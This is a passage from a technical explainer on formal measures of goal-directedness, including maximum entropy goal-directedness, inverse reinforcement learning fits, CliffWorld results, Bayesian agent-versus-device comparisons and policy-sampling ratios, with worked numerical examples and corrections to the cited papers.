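where U_θ is the total utility of an episode and L is the unscaled log-sum-exp. Differentiate with respect to θ. The first term gives β · E[∇U_θ | π]. For the second, the same backward pass as for β gives β times the gradient that the soft-optimal policy expects. The total is

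gradient = β · ( E[∇U_θ | π] − E[∇U_θ | soft-optimal policy] )

The printed algorithm differs from this in two places. Its update line sets θ to β plus the step, instead of θ plus the step. This is clearly a misprint, since β is a single number and θ may be a vector of thousands of weights. The printed gradient also lacks the factor β. This omission changes only the length of the step when β is positive, but reverses its direction when β is negative.

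To see the reversal, give the mouse utility θ for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it, and start from θ = 1 and β = −1. The model mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.27, while the real one does so with probability 0.8. The bracket in the gradient is 0.53. With the factor β, a step of learning rate 1 lowers θ to 0.47 and brings the model up to 0.38. Without it, θ rises to 1.53 and the model drops to 0.18. (The simultaneous step in β pushes the other way, so the search may still recover.)

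A simpler repair is to drop β. Doubling β has the same effect on the policy as doubling the utility function, so if the family contains every multiple of each of its members, we can fix β at 1 and let θ determine the scale. Neural networks with an ordinary output layer form such a family. The Python library imitation, whose code MacDermott and colleagues adapted for their experiments, works this way. Its update contains neither slip, so the slips may not have affected the experiments. A separate β is still useful for families that can't be rescaled, such as networks with bounded outputs.

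### Families with a single peak

Whether the search finds the best member depends on the family. Take first the family of all utility functions over states, with one free number per state. Write w(s) for the product β · u(s), and N(s) for the average number of times per episode that the observed policy lands in state s. The identity becomes

predictive accuracy = Σ N(s) · w(s) − E[Lₕ(s₀)]

The sum is linear in the w(s). The other term is convex by the same backward argument used for β alone, since each action's value at the last decision is linear in the w(s). The accuracy is therefore concave in all the w(s) together, and gradient ascent with small enough steps approaches the global maximum.

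The slope of the accuracy with respect to w(s) is the observed policy's average visits to s minus the soft-optimal policy's. At the maximum, all these differences are zero, so the fitted policy visits each state as often on average as the observed policy does. Substituting this into the identity gives a score of h · ln m minus the entropy of the most random policy with those average visits. Two systems with the same average visits to each state therefore get the same score, even if they choose actions differently.

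Any family that is linear in its parameters has the same guarantee. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) states that, for IRL with a discount factor and such a family, the problem is concave and any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum.

However, the guarantee holds for the product of β and the utilities, not for the two as separate variables. If both are zero, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the true gradient is zero even though the score may be far from its maximum. This point is a saddle point, not a local maximum. A random start will normally avoid it, and optimising the product directly removes it.

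The guarantee can also fail with recorded trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the likelihood of a finite set of recordings need not have a single peak when transitions are random. Its counterexample has two states, two actions, two decisions and one recording. The two unknowns are the utilities of one action in each state at the second decision. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but halfway between them, at (−1, 3), it is 1.64, a worse fit than at either end. Trying a range of values is enough when β is the only unknown, but it isn't practical with forty unknowns.

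They also analyse a loss that stays convex for any recordings. It corresponds to the right-hand side of the identity, with the average recorded utility in the first term and the true transition probabilities in the second. As with β alone, it can misstate the accuracy when the sample is small and the environment is random. A reasonable compromise is to find the utilities with this loss, then score the resulting policy by averaging log-probabilities directly.

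A larger family also fits more of the chance variation in the recordings. When only β was free, the estimate was too high by roughly 1/(2N) nats for N recordings. Under standard likelihood theory, this excess grows in proportion to the number of free parameters. A 40-square grid has 39, since shifting every square by the same constant has no effect, so a hundred recordings would inflate the score by about 0.2 nats. For linear families, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the fitted policy's error on fresh data also shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

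### What a neural network gives up

A neural network can represent the utility function when there are too many states to list in a table, and unlike a table, it can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that the gradient splits into the difference in visits to each state, which comes from planning, and the effect of each network weight on each state's utility, which comes from backpropagation. Each update still requires a complete run of soft value iteration. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes this as a two-level problem, in which the outer level adjusts the utility function and the inner level solves for the policy it implies.

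The accuracy is still concave in the utilities of the states, but those utilities are no longer linear in the parameters. The search can therefore stop at a local maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the output of Algorithm 2 as a lower bound on the score. If sampling replaces the exact calculation of Q-values and expected utilities, the output is only an approximate lower bound.

The risk of missing the global maximum depends on the size of the network. The gradient vanishes either when the visits all match, in which case the search has found the global maximum, or when they don't match but no small change to the weights can move the utilities in the required direction. A network with many more weights than there are states can usually adjust each state's utility separately, which rules out the second case. For example, on a 40-square grid, a network with two input coordinates and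 one hidden layer of 256 units has 1,025 parameters. The 2025 article analyses global optimality for overparameterised networks, so the guarantee is not lost entirely.

The score can also be misleading if the family of utility functions is too small to describe the agent's goal. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the imitation library, fits two utility functions to a near-optimal policy in a CliffWorld gridworld four squares high and seven wide. The first function was linear in the square's coordinates. After 750 iterations, its policy's visits to a single square still differed from the demonstrator's by as much as 12.9 per 40-step episode, and it averaged 116 points to the demonstrator's 325. The second function was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It reduced the largest difference to 0.05 visits, and its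 policy also averaged 325 points. A goal-directedness score that used only the linear family would have missed most of what the agent was doing, although the search over that family has a single peak.

The network's utilities differed considerably from the true ones. It assigned squares just below the top row almost as high a utility as the top row, because a wind in this environment soon blows the agent upwards. This mismatch is a problem for IRL, which aims to recover the true utilities, but not for MEG, which depends only on how well the utilities predict the agent's behaviour.

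### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both of their algorithms in a version of CliffWorld four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the goal in the top right corner. The rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, with probability 0.3, the wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended, so walking directly below the cliff is risky. The agent receives +10 for each step it spends at the goal, −10 for each step on a cliff square, and −1 for each step on any other square.

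For the unknown goal, the family was a neural network over states with one hidden layer of 256 units. All computation ran on a laptop with a four-core Intel i7 processor and 24 GB of memory. The known-goal score is deterministic, but the network's result depends on its random starting weights, so the authors report the mean of several runs. They don't state the horizon, but it must be at least 28 decisions, because the score can't exceed ln 4 per decision and their highest score is 37.8 nats.

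One experiment widened the goal region from one square to four, along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score halves while the unknown-goal score barely changes. With several goal squares, an agent can collect the +10 in more than one way. Once inside the region, it may have several equally good moves that keep it there, and the true utility function doesn't predict which one it will choose. The actual policy, however, consistently goes to the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behavior, and the network can learn such a function. The policy does just as well under this narrower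 utility function, and fewer policies do well under it, so the result is stronger evidence of a goal. For the same reason, the score of the agent that always moves left in the corridor rose when the goal changed from "avoid cell 3" to "stay in cell 1".

In the known-goal column, the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step, although MacDermott and colleagues summarise the column by saying that the score falls as the task gets easier. For an exactly optimal policy, the score depends on how many ways there are to be exactly optimal, not on how easy it is to do fairly well. An extra goal square can create new ties between actions, but it can also break existing ties by making one route the best.

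The other experiment used ε-greedy policies for the environment's own utility function.

| ε | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

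Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random. The small rise in the known-goal column at ε = 0.9 is probably real. If an error always means taking one of the other three actions, the policy is uniform at ε = 0.75, and at ε = 0.9 it weakly avoids the goal because it picks the best action less often than chance.

At ε = 0.1, the score is 2.4 nats with the true utilities and 26.1 nats with the network, which can fit the agent's mistakes better. An ε-greedy policy makes serious and harmless mistakes equally often, whereas a soft-optimal policy makes serious ones far more rarely. With the true utilities, only β can be adjusted, and a β low enough to allow for occasional steps off the cliff also predicts a lot of aimless wandering elsewhere, which the agent doesn't do. The network can change how bad each mistake is relative to the others, for example by making the cliff less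 terrible, until the predicted errors are spread about as evenly as the real ones. A score of 26.1 nats is plausible, because a good predictor can gain up to 0.95 nats per decision when the agent errs on a tenth of its moves.

Even so, 2.4 looks too low. The known-goal score depends only on expected utility, so this figure implies that a policy only 2.4 nats from random choice over the whole episode gets as much expected utility as the noisy agent, which chooses correctly nine times in ten. A random policy seldom crosses ten columns in time, and is even less likely to then stay on the goal square. By a rough estimate, matching the noisy agent's expected utility should take at least twice as many nats. A search that stopped at the wrong β would produce a figure this low, and overshooting is a known problem when total utilities are in the hundreds, as they can be here. The qualitative point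 still holds, but the size of the gap is worth recalculating.

### Checking one column against the other

Comparing the two columns tests the optimiser. If the network can represent the true utility function, that function belongs to the family, and the unknown-goal score can't be lower than the known-goal score. The unknown-goal score is at least as high in every row except the first, where the goal is a single square. There the known-goal score is 37.8 and the network's average is 34.3 ± 2.6.

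The network is large enough to represent any utility function on the 40 squares, at least if it uses the usual ReLU units. Some direction across the grid gives each square a different position along a line. A function made of 39 straight pieces can then pass through any 40 utilities, and ReLU units can compute it with fewer than 256 hidden units. The shortfall of 3.5 nats therefore comes from the search. It isn't trivial, because it means the fitted policies gave the observed behaviour, in geometric mean, about 1/33 of the probability that the true utility function did.

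Stopping too early is one likely cause. The observed policy is optimal, so the best fit lies at infinite β, which for a network means utilities that grow without limit. By default, the library's own program stops after 1,000 iterations, or sooner if no state's visits differ by more than 0.001 or the gradient becomes very small. In the tutorial, the demonstrator was soft-optimal with a finite β, so finite utilities would have fitted it perfectly, but the overall size of the network's weights still grew from 17.5 at iteration 250 to 22 at iteration 750. With only ten recorded episodes as demonstrations, it grew from 20 to 51 without the visits getting any closer.

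Early stopping doesn't easily explain the spread. The policies for wider goals are also optimal, yet their runs differ by only about 0.5 nats, compared with 2.6 for the single square. Perhaps some runs in the first row stalled at a local maximum or on a very flat stretch, while others came close to the known score.

Since every run yields a lower bound, the best run is a better estimate than the mean, and reporting the maximum would have taken no extra computation. A researcher with a plausible goal can also start the network from that goal, or report the larger of that goal's score and the network's. In a world of 40 squares, a table of 40 utilities would have kept the single peak, but the network was used to try out the method for larger problems.

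### Which variables the utility may depend on

The choice of family decides what the score measures, as three families in the corridor show.

| Policy | Goal of ending in cell 3 | Any utility over cells | Any utility over cells and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Always left | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Right, then left | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Uniform random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

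In the last column, every deterministic policy gets the maximum. This follows from a more general result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour: any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly soft-optimal for the utility function ln π(a | s), which rewards the agent for each action according to how likely the policy was to take it. When the family includes this function, the score is h · ln m minus the policy's entropy, so it measures how predictable the system is and gives no information about goals. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

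The score in the third row is lower because the target variables don't include actions. An agent that goes right and then left visits cells 2 and 1 once each, as does an agent that stays put and then goes right. No utility over cells can distinguish them, so the score is half the maximum.

But this protection is only partial. The mouse on the three-by-three grid scored 3.75 nats for the cheese goal because six routes were equally short. Suppose the mouse goes right twice and then up twice, and a new goal assigns 3 to the cheese square, 1 to each of the three squares on the way, and 0 to the rest. That route is then the only optimal one, and the mouse scores the maximum of 5.55 nats. It is hard to tell from one route whether the mouse has this goal or the goal is overfitted to the route. The network in CliffWorld could have fitted a goal to behavior in the same way.

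Leaving out a variable that matters causes the opposite error, so a low score may only mean that the right variable is missing. For example, the mouse that always heads for the cheese finds it equally often on its left and its right. If utility may depend only on the side where the mouse ends up, the mouse seems to choose sides at random and scores 0. If utility may depend on whether it gets the cheese, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that the goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions shows fully only if the instruction is one of the target variables.

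One theorem makes it a little easier to choose which variables to score a system on. If a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the distant outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of what follows from it, which turns any distant goal into a nearby one. So an agent directed towards next week's state of the world is at least as directed towards tomorrow's, and a researcher needn't track consequences indefinitely.

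Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could tell a goal described by some list of propositions from the same goal with one more proposition added. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat now or only to secure a meal for later. Unknown-utility MEG doesn't help to choose between such descriptions, because a family of utility functions that can express the finer distinction also contains the coarser goals, and so always scores at least as high. Nothing in the definition favours the simpler description. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but they don't build such a penalty into MEG.

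## How does a Bayesian comparison of agents and devices produce a score?

MEG counts any improvement over random choice as evidence of a goal. A falling stone's motion is also far from random, but people don't predict its path from a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg instead compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanical rules, and illustrate the contrast with three examples from Dennett. A wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why a stone's path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

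### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The method of Orseau and colleagues uses two sets of hypotheses, one of agents and one of devices. For each set it forms a mixture, which is an average of the predictions of all the members, weighted by their prior probabilities. Let G be the probability that the agent mixture assigns to the recorded actions, given what the system observed, and let D be the same for the device mixture. At even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

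P(agent | trajectory) = G / (G + D)

The log losses −ln G and −ln D, in nats, are easier to work with. The mixture with the lower loss predicts better, and the difference between the losses is the log-odds. If the agent mixture's loss is 3 nats lower, its probability is 0.95.

Averaging over a set loses little log-likelihood compared with picking its best member. A member with prior weight w contributes at least w times its own likelihood, so the mixture's log-likelihood is at most −ln w lower than that member's. With four equally likely goals, the gap is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, however long the trajectory is. The same calculation also gives a posterior probability for each goal. The paper discusses simplicity priors for infinite sets of hypotheses too, but its experiments use small finite worlds.

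### Averaging over the error rate

The agents are ε-greedy, in contrast to the soft-optimal agents of MEG. Suppose that o of the m available actions are optimal at some step. Each optimal action then has probability (1 − ε)/o, and each of the others has ε/(m − o). Over T steps, of which k are optimal for the goal in question, the likelihood is a product of factors 1/o and 1/(m − o), which don't contain ε, and the term (1 − ε)^k · ε^(T−k), which does. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight:

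∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^k · ε^(T−k) dε = k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T steps are optimal. A uniform prior over ε makes every number of optimal choices from 0 to T equally likely, and every order equally likely for a given number. A program only has to count the optimal choices and track how many actions were tied for best.

Because ε can go up to 1, the mixture also includes agents that nearly always avoid the best action, much as MEG allows a negative β. But the mixture fits such behaviour only slightly better than uniform random choice does. If one of the four actions is optimal each time, ten wrong choices out of ten have a negative log-likelihood of 13.4 nats under the mixture and 13.9 under uniform random choice. The difference is small because an agent that avoids the best action could still take any of the other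 three.

### Averaging over 4²⁴ rules

In the experiments, a device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. The cell can be a wall, an empty space, or one of four coloured balloons, and there are four possible moves, which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic rule assigns a move to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 280 trillion.

The method never lists them. It gives each context its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, and averages over all such probabilities with equal weight. The contexts then separate, and each contributes the factor

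(m − 1)! · n₁! · n₂! · … · nₘ! / (n + m − 1)!

where nᵢ is the number of times the system made move i in that context and n is the total. The product of these factors is D. A context that never came up contributes a factor of 1. As with ε, every way of splitting the n visits among the moves is equally likely, and so is every order. The same number can be computed one step at a time, because the predicted probability of move i is always (nᵢ + 1)/(n + m). A table of 24 × 4 counts is all the memory required. (The printed formulas have two slips: the agent formula divides by the set of optimal actions where it should divide by their number, and the device likelihood omits the product over actions.)

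### Ten steps, worked through

Suppose a system follows a corridor towards a balloon. At each of ten steps it chooses among four moves, exactly one of which is optimal. It makes the optimal move nine times and bumps into the side wall once.

Averaging over ε gives 1/(11 × 10), or 1/110. The mistake was one of three possible, so the likelihood for this goal is 1/330, whose negative log is 5.80 nats. The goal's prior weight of 1/4 adds 1.39 nats, for a total of 7.19. This total leaves out the other three goals, and including them can only increase G.

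For the device, all ten steps form a single context with action counts of 9, 1, 0 and 0. There are 286 ways to split ten moves among four actions, and this split can occur in ten orders, so the likelihood is 1/2860 and the negative log-likelihood is 7.96 nats. The agent mixture's negative log-likelihood is 0.77 nats lower, which makes the probability of an agent about 0.68.

Small changes to the setup alter the probability of an agent. If a second balloon lies further along the same corridor, two goals fit equally well, so G doubles and the probability rises to 0.81. If there is only one balloon but the device remembers its last move, as in the experiments, the step after the bump falls in a new context, and the device has to learn from scratch what happens there. Its log loss rises to 8.98 nats, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.86.

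### Goals that change midway

People often switch goals partway through a trajectory, a point Orseau and colleagues take from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which modelled how people infer goals from actions. For example, a person may set off for the kitchen and turn back to answer the door. A mixture over fixed goals fits such a trajectory badly, because each goal explains only part of the path.

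The obvious remedy is a mixture over all sequences of goals, but four goals and 60 steps give 4⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, a paper on data compression, give an algorithm that computes such a sum exactly in time proportional to the number of steps times the number of models. Orseau and colleagues use a slightly simplified version. After each action, it updates the weights of the goals by Bayes' rule and then moves a small share of the total weight back to the prior:

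new weight of a goal = t/(t + 1) · (its posterior weight) + 1/(t + 1) · (its prior weight)

The share 1/(t + 1) acts as the probability of a switch at step t. Because it shrinks over time, allowing for switches lowers the log-probability of the actions of an agent that never switches by at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.2 nats after 66 steps. For their own version, Veness and colleagues prove that with m switches among N models over n steps, the log-probability is at most (m + 1)(ln N + ln n) nats lower than if the right sequence of models were known in advance. For one switch among four goals in 60 steps, the bound is 11 nats.

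The closed form for ε no longer works here. Orseau and colleagues say only that the switching prior and the integral don't work well together, but the likely reason is that the integral predicts each goal's next action from that goal's whole record. If the system spent 20 steps walking away from the green balloon and then turned towards it, the formula would give the next optimal move towards green a total probability of only 1/22. They therefore use 50 fixed values of ε, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and run the switching algorithm once for each. The grid is coarse near zero, since its smallest positive value is 1/49. If an agent errs once in a thousand steps, the log-probability of those steps is about 17 nats lower at that value than at the agent's true error rate. Orseau and colleagues warn that the approximation may degrade after a few hundred steps.

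The switching probability depends only on the time elapsed, although an agent is more likely to change goals in some situations, such as just after reaching one. Later IRL methods learn when switches happen. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent network to compute a probability for each goal at each step from the history of observations. It predicted held-out behaviour better than the alternatives they tested on a gridworld, a mouse labyrinth and recordings of robot arms. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) describes a method that continually updates its estimate of the agent's intention parameter and allows the goal to change.

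### What the computation costs

Planning takes the most computation, because the algorithm must solve the MDP once for each goal to find the optimal actions in each state. It doesn't have to solve it again for each ε, because the values assume the agent will act optimally in the future, so the best actions are the same for every ε. In MEG, each new β changes the soft values and requires another backward pass.

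Scoring a trajectory then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps. With four goals and 66 steps, that is 264 look-ups. The switching version repeats these look-ups for each of the 50 values of ε, for a total of 13,200. The device mixture takes one look-up per step.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with walls and four balloons in fixed positions. An experimenter steered a triangle through the grid, and the method compared how well the two mixtures explained its path. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path under each mixture, in nats. The log-odds are positive when the agent mixture is the better explanation.

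| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Log-odds for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | 34.18 |
| The same path, without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | −27.66 |
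| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 |

(For circling and wall-following, the paper also prints negative log-posteriors of 19.40 and 17.24 for the agent. These don't follow from its own likelihoods, but the verdicts are the same.)

Orseau and colleagues present circling as a typical case of device-like behaviour. If the system circled in a tight loop, with the same turn always following the same move, it would visit four contexts six or seven times each. The log loss would then be 18.1 nats, which is close to the reported figure. The agent mixture has a higher log loss than random guessing, which would score 34.7 nats over 25 steps. The system keeps turning away from whichever balloon it is facing, so treating any one balloon as its goal does not explain its moves.

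The shortest route to the blue balloon takes 36 steps, and the system took 66. A step in the wrong direction wastes two steps and a bump into a wall wastes one, so between 15 and 30 of its moves were mistakes. The agent mixture still scores 11.49 nats higher than the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours. A device that sees one cell ahead also has little information for choosing a move, since the same context calls for different moves in different parts of the grid.

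The detour has log-odds of 11.49, higher than the 6.85 for the direct route to magenta, even though the system that took the direct route pursued its goal more competently. The posterior probability measures how sure we can be that the agent description is better. It tends towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, so a sloppy agent observed for long enough can get a probability as close to 1 as a perfect agent. The posterior over ε, or MEG, is a better measure of *how strongly* a system pursues a goal.

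In the switching example, the system heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The paper calls the first balloon magenta in one place and blue in another.) The switching prior shifts the comparison by 62 nats, enough to change the result from device to agent. Without it, the probability of an agent would be about one in a trillion. The posterior over goals also changes sensibly. On the way back, it favours no single balloon until the system passes the entrance of the middle corridor, and then concentrates on green.

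For the random path, the reported probability of a device is 0.92. But uniform random guessing has a log loss of only 138.6 nats over 100 moves, and both mixtures predict worse than that, though the device mixture is closer. The method assumes that one of the two descriptions is right. If we add uniform random choice as a third hypothesis with equal prior weight, it gets a probability of 0.95, and the device gets 0.05. Any implementation would be more useful with this third hypothesis, because without it a verdict of "device" could mean either a simple rule or no pattern at all.

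All six verdicts match what most people would say on seeing the paths. That is encouraging, but the experimenters drew the paths to illustrate the method. Nobody ran the method on a large collection of systems already known to be agents or devices, so the paper gives no error rate.

### A short list of goals

Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures of goal-directedness assume that goals can be enumerated. This comparison does assume that, since the only goals it considers are wanting a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues themselves remark that one might describe the wall-following system as wanting to avoid walls. That goal is not on the list, so the 25 nats in favour of a device are evidence only against the claim that the system wants a balloon.

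A longer list of goals would be fairer to agents, but it gives each goal a smaller share of the prior probability. Going from 4 to 400 equally likely goals lowers the log prior of each by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If none of the new goals fits the direct route to magenta, the agent's lead shrinks from 6.85 nats to 2.24, and the probability of an agent falls from 0.999 to 0.90. Unknown-utility MEG has no such penalty. A longer list also takes more computation, because 400 goals require solving 400 planning problems. MEG can instead search a continuous family of utility functions by gradient ascent, and MacDermott and colleagues think their approach may scale better partly for this reason.

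### How rich should the devices be?

The result is just as sensitive to how devices are modeled. The paper describes a device as a deterministic rule that errs with probability ε, but the multinomial formula allows any probability distribution over the four moves in each context. This gives the device model three free parameters per context, which take more data to learn than one shared ε.

Taken literally, the description has a device in the ten-step example pick one of four moves as its rule, with prior weight 1/4, and depart from it with probability ε. Its likelihood is then 1/4 × 1/330, the same as the agent's. The probability of an agent drops from 0.68 to 0.50, and "it wants the balloon" explains the behavior no better than "it goes right". For the tight loop, the same change lowers the device's negative log likelihood from 18.1 nats to 8.8. A reduction that large on the direct route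 to magenta would eliminate the agent's lead. The stricter mixture also takes little compute, because the contexts still separate once ε is fixed, and ε itself can be handled with a grid of values.

Giving devices more information can worsen their predictions. A device that could react to its exact position could copy any fixed route, but on a path that never visits the same square twice, every step would be a new context and the device would predict no better than chance.

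Programs make a much richer class of devices. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short Python programs that could explain an observed path, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule with the same ε-noise as above. In tests on a gridworld with walls and coloured blocks, and on a household robot simulator, this method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included a method that infers goals and beliefs. This is not clear evidence for devices over agents, because the gridworld behaviours came from ten hand-written state machines, some of which ran a search algorithm to find, for example, every green block. A program that explains such behaviour well may contain a goal and a planner. Once devices can be arbitrary programs, the class includes agents, and the comparison only tests whether the description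 is shorter with the planner built in.

Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper as Simon McGregor McGill, later raised a more general difficulty. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behaviour is the *only* optimal one for some combination of goal and believed environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the observed behaviour makes success impossible. They call the result a kind of no-go theorem and say the 2018 method is one that has to overcome it. In their view, the agent and device descriptions explain the same system in different ways and don't compete. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) add that the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether the two can be separated this way even in principle.

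The theorem shows that optimality alone can't separate agents from devices, so the priors have to. It doesn't invalidate the calculation, because none of the four balloon goals merely copies the observed behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions of goals are more natural. The 2018 method at least gives a numerical answer, relative to an observer's priors.

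### Too few choices, and lucky rocks

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Discovering Agents*. One is that a system with very few possible behaviours can't be usefully compressed. This also holds in the formulas. Suppose a mouse chooses once between left and right, with cheese as the only candidate goal. Both mixtures give its choice a probability of 1/2, so the posterior stays at 0.50. It also stays there after ten correct choices with the cheese always on the right, since both mixtures then give 1/11. But if the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, a device that sees the cheese must learn a separate response for each side. Its likelihood is 1/36, while the agent's is still 1/11 because one goal explains the responses to both situations, so the probability of an agent rises to 0.77.

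Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose to call a system an agent only if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. Checking this requires experiments on the system. The Bayesian comparison can use such experiments too, by multiplying the likelihoods of recordings from several layouts before averaging over goals and rules. If someone moved the magenta balloon and the triangle still went to the old spot, the magenta balloon would no longer be the most likely goal.

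## Can sampled policies and a classifier replace the search over goals?

MEG and the agent–device comparison both test particular goals. Xu and Rivera's sampling ratio measures how much more likely a policy is to result from solving for a random utility function than from drawing a policy at random, so it doesn't require specifying a goal.

### Three ways to draw a policy

Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in every state. With S states and m actions, each deterministic policy has probability 1/m^S. Uniform reward sampling draws a utility between −1 and 1 for every transition or every state, then takes an optimal policy for those utilities. Uniform sparsity sampling gives random utilities to only some transitions or states and leaves the rest at or near zero, as a crude way to favour simple goals.

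Any two of these schemes define a score, with the more goal-directed scheme in the numerator. Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, so the full method also samples an error level and accepts near-optimal policies. Xu and Rivera used exactly optimal policies for the small MDPs below.

Uniformly drawn policies have an average score of 1, so if some score higher, others must score lower. Planning ahead moves a score away from 1. Suppose instead that every transition has its own random utility and the agent cares only about its next move. Each action is then equally likely to be best, so each policy is equally likely to be optimal. This short-sighted agent's policies are therefore uniformly random, and their average score is 1.

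Xu and Rivera argue more loosely that short-sighted policies should score *low*, because many other policies would obtain the same immediate utility. This doesn't follow, because with four actions every policy, short-sighted or not, makes the same choice in any given state as a quarter of all policies.

### A world with two states

An agent in a world with two states, A and B, can either stay or switch. Each state has a random utility, which the agent collects whenever it is there. The best policy is to stay in the state with the higher utility and to switch when in the other.

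| Action in A | Action in B | Chance of being optimal | Chance under uniform policy sampling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Switch | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Switch | Stay | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Switch | Switch | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The last two policies are optimal only if the two utilities are exactly equal, which has probability zero. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the same world to show that drawing utilities uniformly makes some policies more likely than others. Lazzati and Metelli regard this as a defect for IRL, since a neutral prior shouldn't prejudge what the demonstrator will do. They construct another prior that makes all deterministic policies equally likely. Under that prior every policy would score 1, because it removes all the differences in likelihood that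 Xu and Rivera's score relies on.

The scores also depend on what the utilities are assigned to. Suppose each of the four transitions has its own utility and the agent is very far-sighted. The agent then has three loops to choose from: staying in A, staying in B, and going back and forth, which earns the average of the two crossing utilities. Going back and forth is best in 7/24 of cases, so the policy that always switches now scores 1.17 instead of 0. The two policies that settle in one state drop from 2 to 1.42, and the policy that always stays still scores 0.

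In another world from Lazzati and Metelli, the agent can stay in the first state or leave it for good. In the second state, both actions keep it there, but each has its own random utility. A very far-sighted agent stays in the first state only if staying has a higher utility than either action in the second, which happens a third of the time. Policies that leave therefore score 4/3 and policies that stay score 2/3. Going where there are more options scores higher because the best of them is likely to be better.

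### Why counting samples fails

In the two-state world, we could estimate the scores by drawing a few hundred utility functions, solving the MDP for each, and counting how often each policy came up. But an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. A policy with a neutral score turns up about once in a million draws. To estimate its probability to within about 10%, we would need to see it about a hundred times, which would mean solving the MDP about 100 million times.

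Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 utility functions for MDPs with random transition probabilities and found an optimal policy for each. The most common optimal policy occurred between one and three times. They describe the distribution of optimal policies as roughly uniform. It may be, but the count is weak evidence of that. If all policies were equally likely, about 48 pairs of draws would give the same policy, and the most common policy would usually occur twice. If half the policies were never optimal and the other half all scored 2, the most common policy would still occur two or three times.

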